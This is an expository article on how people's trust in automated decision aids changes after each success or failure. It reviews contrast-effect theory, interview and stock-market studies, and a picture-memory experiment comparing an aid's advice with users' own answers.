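# Contrast effects in how people judge automated aids, and how they change trust

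## Trust in an automated aid and how it is measured

An automated aid gives a person a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include diagnostic software that advises a doctor and a control-room fault-finder that identifies the broken valve and waits for the operator to confirm the repair. People revise their trust in an aid as they watch it succeed and fail. How much they revise it depends on whether the aid was right and on what they compare it with: their own unaided answer, the final result, the difficulty of the task, or another system. A contrast effect occurs when a comparison pushes a judgement away from the standard of comparison, so that the same aid looks better beside something worse.

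Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, begin with two invented, medically identical patients, Mark and Brian, who both find blood in their stools. A clinical decision system rates both at very low risk of colon cancer and advises against a colonoscopy. Mark, a hypochondriac with full insurance, asks for one anyway. Doctors find and remove cancerous polyps, and he lives. Brian, who is short of money, goes without one and soon learns that he has colon cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, and each is a reason to trust it less, but should trust fall by the same amount?

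One can argue that they should, since the advice was equally bad and only Mark's temperament and insurance made the difference. Yang and colleagues suspected that people would not react that way, and ran what they believed to be the first experiment on how such comparisons affect trust from moment to moment. To follow the experiment, a reader needs to know how they defined and measured trust.

### Trust and reliance

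Scholars have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and even as the risky act itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, defines it as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a machine or another person. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is what the person does with the aid, such as following its recommendation or accepting its diagnosis without checking it.

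Lee and See link trust to behaviour through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. An observer who judged trust by behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that the operator distrusted the controller.

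Trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance varies from case to case, so the two can differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the example of someone who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, without having properly assessed its advice.

Trust in an automated aid should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the aid can do. People can trust and rely on an aid too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

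### From one questionnaire to a rating after every trial

For a long time most experimenters measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. One common questionnaire has twelve statements, including that the aid is dependable and that it is deceptive. Another asks how predictable the aid is and how far the user can count on it. Studies of this kind linked trust to more than two dozen factors, including the user's age and culture and the aid's reliability. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this approach the "snapshot" view. They object that two people can report the same trust when it is measured, even though one has been gaining trust and the other losing it.

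The alternative is to ask after every trial, a trial being one round of the task: the aid makes a recommendation, the person decides, and the result appears. Yang and colleagues used a slider with "I don't trust it at all" at one end and "I trust it completely" at the other, and converted its position to a number from 0 to 100. The quantity of interest is then the trust adjustment, the rating after one trial minus the rating after the trial before:

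adjustment(i) = trust(i) − trust(i − 1)

The first trial has no trial before it, so 40 trials yield 39 adjustments. Each adjustment follows either an aid success (the recommendation was correct) or an aid failure (the recommendation was wrong). The person's final answer does not affect this classification. Mark and Brian both had an aid failure, although Mark's story ended well.

Suppose two people use the same aid for three trials (the numbers are made up).

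| Trial | Aid's recommendation | First user's trust | Adjustment | Second user's trust | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 60 | – | 60 | – |
| 2 | correct | 62 | +2 | 70 | +10 |
| 3 | wrong | 57 | −5 | 57 | −13 |

A questionnaire given after the third trial would not distinguish these two people, because it measures only the sum of their adjustments, which is −3 for both. The question about Mark and Brian concerns a single adjustment, specifically whether the same aid failure lowers a person's trust by the same number of points when the final results differ.

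### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Guo and Yang identify three patterns in how trust changes, based on earlier experiments. Continuity means trust after one trial depends strongly on trust after the previous trial. Negativity bias means an aid's failure lowers trust more than its success raises it. Stabilisation means trust settles as a person keeps using the same aid.

The first two go back to an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automatic controller. Over three days, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults at trials 26 and 40. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, trust rose slowly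 while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault, a pattern known as negativity bias.

The equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings shows that trust carries over from one trial to the next. The equation, reprinted in Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, predicts the current rating from the previous rating, the size of any fault and the performance of the plant. The previous rating has a weight of 0.570. Other things equal, someone whose trust was one point lower after the last trial will therefore rate the system 0.57 points lower on this one and about 0.32 points lower on the next, with the effect continuing to shrink after that. The abstract of Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.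 Moray told Raeth and Reising that ratings from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, so the last rating seems to reflect whatever the participants retained of the earlier ones.

The performance term represents how well the operator and the machinery did together, and it enters the equation separately from the fault. So already in 1992, people's trust in the automation followed the joint result as well as the machine's own errors. This does not show that anyone judged unfairly, because the joint result is partly evidence about the machine.

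*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined how long the damage from a failure lasts. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid named the fault and, once the student confirmed, carried out the repair. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but they had to click to see each one. The experimenters told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always check.

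The trust results come from two of the four groups, which worked through four half-hour blocks. The aid correctly diagnosed 20 faults over these blocks. It gave one group a wrong diagnosis at the start and both groups a wrong one at the end. Students rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and once more at the end. These ratings are less detailed than ratings after every trial, but they are enough to show how trust changed across the blocks.

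Both groups began with fairly high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose further over the first three blocks, then fell after the failure at the end to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, the early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then recovered slowly, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for the single bad one. The second failure reduced trust less than the first.

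The figure of 20 is rough because it comes from one failure in one group of about two dozen students, who gave five ratings each. The scale may also account for part of the asymmetry, since a rating that starts at 8 out of 10 can rise by only two points but fall by seven. Rarity may contribute too, because failures were scarce both in Berlin and in the pasteurisation plant, and users may learn more from a rare event than from a common one. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a memory task in which the aid failed on as many as 12 of 40 trials.

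The longer report of the Berlin experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also describes a case in which trust and reliance diverged. Students who had met an early failure called up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. Over the following blocks, the students who had met a failure came to report about as much trust in the aid as they had at first, but they kept checking nearly all the readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students across all four groups who had never seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

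The evidence that trust stabilises comes from *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017). Participants steered four simulated drones while searching the drones' pictures for threats, helped by a detector that was 70, 80 or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and on average it levelled off. A particular user's trust may follow a different course, however. When Guo and Yang fitted a mathematical model to 39 of these participants individually, they found three types of people, two of which they named "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

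### What a single self-rating can miss

Studies of trust adjustment nearly always measure trust with one question, because people don't want to fill in twelve items after every trial. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work, since trust may have several aspects that one slider cannot measure separately.

Their data suggest that the choice of instrument matters. Right after the last trial, the same participants answered the two longer questionnaires. The final slider rating averaged 56.6 among people whose aid had been 70% reliable and 73.8 among those whose aid had been 80% reliable, a difference of 17 points. The same groups averaged 50.6 and 54.1 on one questionnaire, and 53.3 and 55.9 on the other. Ratings within each group varied widely, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Items about deceit and integrity, which a few more correct answers would hardly change,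 don't seem to explain the smaller differences on the questionnaires, because the second one asks mostly about performance and predictability and its averages differed just as little. Since the two kinds of measure can give different results, some recent experimenters collect both. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) pairs one overall rating from 1 to 100 with multi-item scales, to see whether the general judgement agrees with the specific ones.

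Asking participants how much they trust an aid can influence their answer. A participant who rates the aid just after it fails may guess that the experimenter expects trust to drop. Manzey and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the trust question among 18 items about all parts of the spacecraft. A trust slider that appears after every trial can't be hidden this way.

An unchanged rating is hard to interpret. The user may have considered the latest result and learned nothing new from it, or may have left the slider where it was out of habit. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether a person's report changes after new evidence from how far it moves when it does. A mean adjustment combines the two. If half the users keep their rating and the other half lower theirs by 10 points, the mean change is −5, even though no user changed their rating by that amount.

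Finally, a trust rating does not measure what the user will do next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out to test the link between the two by comparing the trust users reported at the end of the previous problem with their switch rate, the share of disagreements in which they give up their own first answer for the AI's. The Berlin team could see reported trust and behavior diverge only because its software had logged every reading the students opened.

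## What a contrast effect is and how it is studied

The same grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. The philosopher John Locke described the water effect in the seventeenth century. More than six hundred years before him, the physicist Ibn al-Haytham noticed that spots of the same paint look darker or paler depending on what surrounds them. Psychologists have since found similar shifts in judgements of people, prices and crimes. Yang and colleagues drew on this research when they suggested that people judge an aid's answer against their own, and their idea shares some of its old measurement problems.

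### Target, standard, dimension and shift

In a contrast effect, a person judges one thing (the target) in the presence or the wake of another (the standard). The person judges both on the same dimension, such as lightness or competence. The standard then makes a difference to the judgement:

shift = judgement of the target with the standard − judgement of the target alone

A contrast effect is a shift in judgment away from the standard of comparison. Suppose an interviewer would give an applicant 5 out of 10 if she were the only one that day. Giving her a 4 after an excellent applicant, or a 6 after a poor one, would be contrast. Assimilation is a shift towards the standard, which here would mean a 6 after the excellent applicant and a 4 after the poor one.

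A contrast effect occurs only when the two things are comparable. A television reporter looks shorter beside a tall basketball player, but not beside a tall building.

Many experiments have no condition in which people judge the target alone. They compare judgements made after a high standard with judgements made after a low one. If ratings are lower after the high standard, there is contrast overall. But without the target-alone condition, researchers cannot tell whether the high standard lowered ratings, the low standard raised them, or both.

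Yang and colleagues define the effect more loosely, as judgements being "unintentionally affected by previous or simultaneous stimuli". This wording would also cover assimilation, but the researchers predict a specific direction in their hypotheses. People should gain more trust when the aid succeeds where they failed, and lose more when it fails where they succeeded. The definition is better without "unintentionally", which suggests a mistake, because people may compare two things on purpose and for good reason.

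Contrast can be simultaneous, when the standard and the target appear together, as with the grey patches, or successive, when the standard comes first, as with the water. A trial with an automated aid has elements of both. In Yang and colleagues' memory task, participants gave their own answer first, and the computer then reminded them of it while displaying the aid's recommendation.

Showing items together instead of one at a time can reverse the direction of the shift. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987), in *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, showed people photographs of faces. When the faces came one at a time, people rated the same face higher in a series of mostly less attractive faces, which is successive contrast. When the faces came in pairs, a face's rating moved towards that of the face beside it, which is assimilation. Geiselman, Haight and Kimata (1984),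 in *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, also found assimilation when they placed an average face between two others.

The word "contrast" has an unrelated meaning in statistics, a planned comparison of group means. The analyst chooses weights that sum to zero, multiplies each mean by its weight, and tests whether the total differs from zero. If three groups have mean trust adjustments of −4, −6 and −8, the weights 1, 0 and −1 compare the first group with the third and give a difference of 4. The groups might differ only in age, so a significant contrast of this kind does not show that anyone compared the aid with anything.

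### Three accounts of how a standard changes a judgement

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against a running average of what they have experienced, which he called the adaptation level. Each new stimulus contributes to the average, along with the background and the lasting effects of older experience. A stimulus that matches the average seems neutral, and any other seems high or low depending on how far above or below the average it is. In this account, contrast occurs because a run of heavy weights, for example, raises the average, so that a medium weight falls below it and feels light.

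Allen Parducci's experiments in the 1960s contradicted this theory. An average contains no information about how far apart the extremes are, or about how many items lie below the target, and Parducci found that people respond to both. His range-frequency theory describes a judgement as a compromise between two habits. One is to divide the span from the lowest to the highest item into equal parts, one for each category of the rating scale. The other is to use each category equally often. In symbols:

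J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the target's position in the range, (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest). F is its position in the ranking, (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), counting from the bottom. The weight w is usually about 0.5 and rises when the presentation draws attention to the extremes. J runs from 0 to 1, so on a seven-point scale the rating is 1 + 6J.

For example, an interviewer sees six applicants, one of whom scores 60 on a test. The table shows the calculation of her rating in three different groups, using invented scores and w = 0.5.

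| The other five scores | Average of all six | R | F | J | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 20, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 35, 40, 45, 50, 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 5.5 |

In the second group, her rating is almost two points lower than in the first. The range is the same, so the whole drop comes from her rank. Helson's theory also predicts a drop, because the average has risen from 50 to 70. The third group has the same average as the first, 50, so Helson's theory predicts no change if the adaptation level is simply the average. But range-frequency theory predicts a rise from 4.9 to 5.5, because the range is narrower without the star applicant.

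In their experiment with single faces, Wedell and colleagues varied the range of attractiveness and the mix of attractive and unattractive faces, and both affected the ratings as range-frequency theory predicts. Adding more categories to the rating scale led to higher ratings but did not reduce the contrast.

Both theories explain contrast, but neither explains why a face should look better beside an attractive one. The inclusion/exclusion model, which Schwarz and Bless (1991) proposed in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, explains how the same information can produce either effect. According to Bless and Schwarz (2010), a person who evaluates something builds mental pictures of the target and the standard from whatever comes to mind most easily at the time. If a piece of information goes into the picture of the target, the judgement moves towards that information, which is assimilation.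 Contrast occurs when the person keeps the information out of the target and uses it to build the standard.

Schwarz and Bless tested the model by asking people how trustworthy politicians are. Participants who first thought about politicians involved in scandals rated politicians in general as less trustworthy than other participants did, presumably because the scandal-ridden ones belong to that group. But they rated specific other politicians as more trustworthy. One politician is not part of another, so the scandal-ridden ones could only serve as a standard of comparison.

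The same reasoning may explain the face ratings, since people who see three faces together may judge them partly as a group. Geiselman and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, a "generalized halo effect" within a group. One of their results fits the inclusion/exclusion model less well. Ratings shifted towards the neighbouring faces whether or not the experimenter presented the three people as connected, but if grouping causes the assimilation, one might expect a larger shift when they were.

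The model's weakness is that it fits any result unless a researcher can say beforehand whether people will include or exclude the information. Cunha and Shulman (2011), in *Assimilation and Contrast in Price Evaluations*, suggest basing this prediction on the person's goal. A shopper who wants to tell products apart should show contrast, so that a price cut on the cheapest product makes the others seem more expensive. Range-frequency theory makes the same prediction, because a lower minimum moves every other price up the range. A shopper who wants an impression of the whole category should instead show assimilation.

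Contrast is only one possible result of comparing an automated aid with a standard. When a user answers wrongly and the aid answers correctly, the user may take their own answer as the standard, which makes the aid look good. But a user who sees both answers as the work of one team may also count the error against the aid.

### Laboratory experiments

The best-known experiment on job interviews is by Wexley, Yukl, Kovacs and Sanders (1972). *The Contrast Effect in a Competency Based Situational Interview* (Mills, 2004) describes its design. Each participant watched three videotaped interviews and rated the last. The first two applicants, who set the standard, were both strong, both average or both weak, and the third was strong, average or weak. The experimenters used every combination except average after average, which made eight conditions. Because they chose the tapes, they knew that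 a third applicant at a given level was equally good whoever had come before.

Later authors disagree about the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues report that the first two applicants accounted for up to 12% of the variance in ratings of the third. Mills puts the figure at only 1 or 2% when the third applicant was strong or weak, but at 80% when the third applicant was average.

The two reports may be calculating shares of different total variances. If everyone rates the same tape of an average applicant, none of the variance in ratings comes from differences in applicant quality, so the preceding tapes can account for a large share of it. In a pool of strong, average and weak applicants, most of the variance comes from real differences between them, so the preceding tapes account for a smaller share. The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to how many points an applicant gains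 or loses because of the preceding tapes.

Contrast plausibly affects average applicants most, since the evidence about them is the least clear. Field studies only partly support this. In a speed-dating experiment by Bhargava and Fisman (2014), contrast was strongest for moderately attractive partners, but a study of company earnings found about as much contrast for middling results as for good and bad ones.

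Kenrick and Gutierres (1980) did the classic work on contrast effects in physical attractiveness. According to Hartzmark and Shue's summary in *A Tough Act to Follow* (2017), male students rated female students as less attractive after watching videos of beautiful actresses. In 1989 Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg reported that men felt less attraction and love for their own partners after looking at erotica. Other researchers later repeated the 1989 study, with advice from Kenrick on materials and procedure, and did not find the effect. One of them told PsyPost that such effects "are either very small, or may not exist". The failed replication does not refute the 1980 result, which was about strangers. A man knows far more about his partner than about someone in a photograph, so seeing an actress on a screen may hardly change his view of his partner.

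### Field studies

Mills studied whether trained interviewers show contrast when real jobs depend on their ratings, using 694 interviews from an airline that was hiring cabin crew. In 237 of them, he could identify the applicant the same assessors had seen just before. Applicants were less likely to get the job when the previous applicant had scored higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.145, or about 2% of the variance). The correlation between the two applicants' scores was −0.105, which could easily be chance.

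Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 at a consulting company. Each grant evaluator saw twelve applicants over a weekend, while each company evaluator usually saw three in a day. In the grant interviews, 37% of applicants got a yes, and an applicant's chance of getting one fell by about 6 percentage points if the previous applicant had got one. At the consulting company, 31% got a yes, and the drop was about 13 percentage points.

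In the grant interviews, all the other applicants an evaluator saw had some influence on the vote for a given applicant, but the previous one had about three times the average influence. The link between consecutive votes roughly halved when they were an hour or more apart, and it almost disappeared overnight. The grant programme later added a warning about contrast effects to its briefing for evaluators. Radbruch and Schiprowski detected no improvement, and their estimates rule out the contrast effect having shrunk by half or more.

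They explain these results with a model that resembles Helson's, except that memory determines the average:

value of the applicant = quality + salience × (quality − norm)

The norm is an average of earlier applicants, in which recent applicants and those similar to the current one count most because they come to mind first. Salience is the weight the evaluator gives to the difference between the current applicant and the norm, and it grows with the size of that difference. Consistent with this model, the previous applicant affected evaluators' votes more when the two applicants shared a sex, field of study or background.

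Hartzmark and Shue looked for contrast effects in the stock market, where professional traders have an incentive to correct one another's mistakes. When a company reports its quarterly earnings, its share price reacts to the surprise, which is the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. Hartzmark and Shue examined 75,897 earnings announcements from 1984 to 2013. They compared companies with similar surprises and asked whether the price reaction depended on what large companies had announced the day before.

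When the previous day's surprises were in the best tenth, today's company earned a return about half a percentage point lower than when they were in the worst tenth. Surprises from two or three days earlier made no significant difference. The distortion disappeared within about 50 trading days, which suggests that investors had mispriced the shares and later corrected the price. A delayed but sensible response to real information should not reverse.

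### Changed opinion or changed use of the scale

After seeing a strong applicant, an interviewer may rate the next one lower without thinking less of them, because seeing what a 9 looks like can change how the interviewer uses the number 5. Similarly, a person can speak of a large mouse and a small elephant without believing that the mouse is bigger. Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) asked whether contrast effects in consumers' ratings are changes in how people think of a product or only in how they anchor the rating scale. Yang and colleagues cite their paper among the demonstrations of contrast.

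One test is to replace the rating with an answer whose meaning does not depend on what else is being judged, such as an estimate in kilograms or a sum of money. Another is to have people choose between targets. If only the use of the scale has changed, all the ratings should move together and the choices should stay the same. The earnings study passes the first test because a share price is an amount that somebody paid. For an automated aid, the corresponding check is to measure reliance. If a user's trust rating falls by five points but the user follows the aid as often as before, the user may only be using the slider differently.

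A contrast effect can do harm even if it changes only how people use a rating scale and not what they think. Evaluators for the German grant rated applicants from 1 to 10, and an 8 counted as a yes. An applicant whose rating drops from 8 to 7 loses that yes vote, whatever the evaluator really thinks. In both of Radbruch and Schiprowski's data sets, one more yes vote for a preceding applicant lowered the next applicant's chance of final success by about a fifth.

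Rating can also hide contrast. In most studies of faces, participants rate every face, so each answer may pull the next one towards it. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a British study from 2021 that separated the effect of seeing a face from the effect of rating it. Participants looked at one face without rating it, then rated the next. Their ratings shifted away from other people's ratings of the first face. In experiments on trust adjustment, a tendency to repeat the last rating would likewise make adjustments look smaller than the underlying changes in opinion.

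### Order that is not random

Comparing neighbours in a sequence is informative only if the quality of one doesn't predict the quality of the next. If a scheduler alternates strong and weak applicants, ratings will alternate too, even without a contrast effect. If strong applicants tend to come together, the pattern will look like assimilation and may hide real contrast.

Even random order creates a small bias within a fixed group. An applicant cannot come before herself, so those who might precede a strong applicant are slightly weaker, on average, than the whole group. Radbruch and Schiprowski corrected for this bias when they checked the order.

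The best remedy is to randomise the order. Kessler, Low and Shan did so with résumés and found that employers rated a résumé lower when it followed a white man's. Researchers who cannot randomise can check whether consecutive candidates are related in quality. This requires a measure of quality that the evaluator has not influenced, because the evaluator's own scores already reflect any contrast effect and the evaluator's general leniency. Each applicant in Radbruch and Schiprowski's data had two more ratings, from evaluators who had seen different predecessors. By that measure, one applicant's quality was unrelated to the next applicant's. Mills had only the assessors' own scores. He pointed out that leniency makes contrast harder to detect in such data, because a generous pair of assessors gives both applicants higher scores.

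Hartzmark and Shue used the scheduling of earnings announcements. Companies usually set the date weeks ahead, before they can know what other companies will report the previous day.

In Yang and colleagues' memory task, the experimenters set how often the aid was right, but whether participants were right depended on their own memory. The two kinds of trial that a contrast effect compares may therefore differ in other ways, such as how hard the pictures were to tell apart.

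### Quotas and the expectation that a run will end

An evaluator may also mark an applicant down after several good ones because of a quota, official or not, rather than because the applicant seems worse. Mills noticed that the airline's assessors felt they had to select a certain number of recruits each week. Simonsohn and Gino (2013) studied about 9,000 interviews for a business school and found that when the average score of earlier applicants that day was 0.75 points higher on a five-point scale, the next applicant's predicted score was about 0.075 points lower. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Want to Ace That Interview?*, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the admission test to make up for this drop. Simonsohn and Gino attribute it to interviewers avoiding too many high or low scores in one day.

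The two explanations predict different patterns over the day. If interviewers are keeping to a quota, earlier scores should matter more as places run out, and in the business-school interviews they did. If interviewers are contrasting each applicant with the previous one, the effect should weaken as they see more people to compare with. In the German grant interviews it fell from about 10 percentage points near the start to about 3 near the end. Both processes may occur, since the grant evaluators also marked applicants down when the others in their group were strong, including others the evaluators met later.

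Another possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of good luck must soon end. An evaluator who has just said yes may expect the next applicant to be weak and interpret ambiguous answers as signs of weakness. Radbruch and Schiprowski note that other economists have used this fallacy to explain alternating decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, without ruling out contrast effects.

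One test for the gambler's fallacy is to look at streaks, because someone who expects a run to end should expect it more strongly after two good applicants than after one. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign of this. They also used the consulting company's separate scores for cognitive skills, such as mathematics, and other skills, such as teamwork. An applicant's cognitive score fell nearly three times as much after a predecessor with strong cognitive skills as after one who was equally strong in the other skills. Someone who simply believed that a weak applicant was due would lower the score equally in both cases.

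In the stock market, the timing of price changes can show whether investors misjudge news or form wrong expectations before it arrives. If one company announced good news and investors expected the next day's news from another company to be bad, they would sell the second company's shares a day early. Hartzmark and Shue found that prices were distorted only after the second company released its own figures, and concluded that investors had misjudged the news itself.

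## Comparing the aid's answer with one's own

People who use an automated aid can often compare its answer with the one they gave, or would have given, without it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a second pair of invented patients, Amy and Marina, who both have a painful patch of skin. A doctor diagnoses cancer in Amy but not in Marina. A clinical decision system diagnoses it in both, and an expert review confirms both of the system's diagnoses. The system did equally well on the two patients, but it did better than the doctor only on Marina. If the doctor judges the system by contrast with their own diagnosis, they should trust it more after Marina's case than after Amy's.

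To test this, an experimenter needs a task that people get wrong fairly often, and must know what each person would have answered alone. Yang and colleagues used a picture memory test.

### The picture-memory task

Seventy-five adults took part, with an average age of 23. Sixty came to the laboratory, and 15 used its computer remotely because of the pandemic. Each earned $10 plus a bonus of $1 to $5 based on performance.

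Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down whatever they knew about four famous people, a filler task that kept the memory test from being too easy. The test itself had 40 trials. On each one, two pictures appeared side by side, one from the earlier series and one new, and the participant had to pick the old one. A trial went like this:

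1. The participant picked a picture and rated their confidence on a slider that ran from completely guessing to completely certain.
2. The computer reminded them of their choice and displayed the aid's recommendation, left or right, which it attributed to an image recognition algorithm.
3. The participant made a final choice, which could be the same or different.
4. The computer told them whether the final choice was correct.
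5. The participant rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

The feedback in step 4 covered only the final choice, but because there were only two pictures, participants could also work out whether their first answer and the aid's advice had been correct. For example, someone who picked the left picture, switched to the right one on the aid's advice and then learned that the final choice was wrong could infer that their first answer had been correct.

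The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90% of trials, depending on the participant's group, so it failed 12, 8 or 4 times in 40. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed. Yang and colleagues set the lower limit at 70% because an earlier meta-analysis had found that an aid below that level may do more harm than good. People in the laboratory finished the 40 trials in about nine minutes. They spent about 13 seconds on each trial, which included two choices and two ratings, so the trust ratings are quick impressions.

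### The eight performance patterns

The first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which makes eight performance patterns. In pattern 011, for example, the participant's first answer was wrong, the aid's recommendation was right, and the participant's final answer was right. The table gives the average trust adjustment after each pattern. The standard deviation shows how much participants differed.

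| Pattern | First answer | Aid | Final answer | Participants who showed it | Mean adjustment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 68 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | – | – |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 72 | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 71 | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 63 | −5.0 | 4.6 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 63 | −3.7 | 4.4 |
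| 110 | right | right | wrong | 5 | – | – |
| 111 | right | right | right | 73 | +1.2 | 1.0 |

Trust rose after all three patterns in which the recommendation was correct and fell after all three in which it was wrong. Each change differed reliably from zero.

Yang and colleagues left 001 and 110 out of the analysis because they almost never occurred. In both, the participant and the aid choose the same picture, and the participant then switches to the other one. This is rare because agreement from the aid is a reason to keep an answer.

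Without these two patterns, the experiment can compare the effects of right and wrong first answers when the aid succeeds only if the participant's final answer was right. When the aid fails, it can compare them only if the final answer was wrong.

### The two contrast tests

Yang and colleagues compared 011 with 111 to test whether an aid's success earns more trust when the participant was wrong alone. Trust rose by 1.9 points on the 100-point scale after 011 and by 1.2 after 111, a gap of 0.7 points. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand (p < .001). Cohen's d, here the average gap divided by the spread of the gaps across participants, was 0.53, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

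An aid's failure should lower trust more when the participant was right without its help. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared 000, where trust fell by 4.2 points, with 100, where it fell by 5.0. The 0.8-point difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small (d = 0.24) and misses the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .07). They call the result marginally significant, and it is best read as suggestive.

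The gap after failures is slightly larger in points than the gap after successes, but the evidence for it is weaker because participants' reactions to failures varied so widely, as the standard deviations in the table show. Ranges calculated from the reported test statistics show that the data are compatible with a true gap of about 0.4 to 1.0 points after successes, and of just below zero to about 1.7 points after failures.

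Aid failures were also scarce, so each participant's average rests on few ratings. Windsor, Dering and Donaldson (2026), in *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, gave students a similar picture test, and their 64 usable participants chose correctly 62% of the time. At that rate, a person with the 90% reliable aid would see it fail after a wrong first answer only once or twice in the session. Yang and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect large effects. They had 58 people who showed both patterns, but would have needed about 136 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24. A p-value of .07 from such a test weakly supports the effect and doesn't count against it.

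Pattern 101, in which participants were right alone and kept their answer when the aid contradicted them, gives another reason for caution about failures. These participants lost 3.7 points of trust, less than the 4.2 points lost by people who were wrong from the start (000). Having been right alone went with a larger loss only when participants gave up the right answer for the aid's wrong one. However, comparing 101 with 000 is not a fair test of the hypothesis, because the final result also differs and may itself affect trust. The fair comparison would be with 001, which only one participant produced.

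An earlier paper, *How users adjust trust in automation* (Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto, 2016), reported that people appreciate a correct recommendation less when they are more capable of doing the task themselves. Its abstract mentions no corresponding effect for wrong recommendations. The effect for correct recommendations has therefore appeared in two studies led by the same researcher, while the only evidence of an effect for wrong ones is the marginal result from the later experiment.

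The earlier study describes the success effect as capable users appreciating good advice less, while the later one describes it as users who fail appreciating it more. The data can't show which description is right, because every participant gave an answer first. As in many of the classic contrast experiments, no one judged the target alone, which here would mean seeing the aid's advice before having an answer to compare it with.

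The ratings also do not show whether an extra 0.7 points of trust changed anyone's behaviour. Yang and colleagues recorded every first and final choice, but they report no test of whether people followed the aid more readily after a trial on which it had corrected them. It would be unsafe to assume that they did. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people identified colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100% or fell from 100 to 50%. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ at any point, yet people depended on the aid more when it was more reliable.

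### Failures against successes, and the role of reliability

To test for negativity bias, Yang and colleagues compared patterns in the same table that differ only in whether the aid's recommendation was right. When the person's first and final answers were both wrong, an aid failure lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. Failures moved trust about two and a half to three times as far as successes, with d = 0.66 for the first comparison and 0.62 for the second (both p < .001).

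These effects are larger than either contrast effect, and the design supports them better. The participant and the aid agreed on the failure trial in the first comparison and disagreed on it in the second. The failure had the stronger effect both times, so disagreement can't be the cause of the negativity bias.

The bias was even stronger among professionals. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photograph matched a prescription. The AI system that helped them was right about 79% of the time, and they too rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every trial. Correct predictions changed their trust by 3.0 points on average, and incorrect ones by 15.8. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why the pharmacists reacted so much more strongly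 to errors than the students in the memory task did. One possible reason is that the software told the pharmacists on each trial whether the AI had been right, whereas the students had to work it out.

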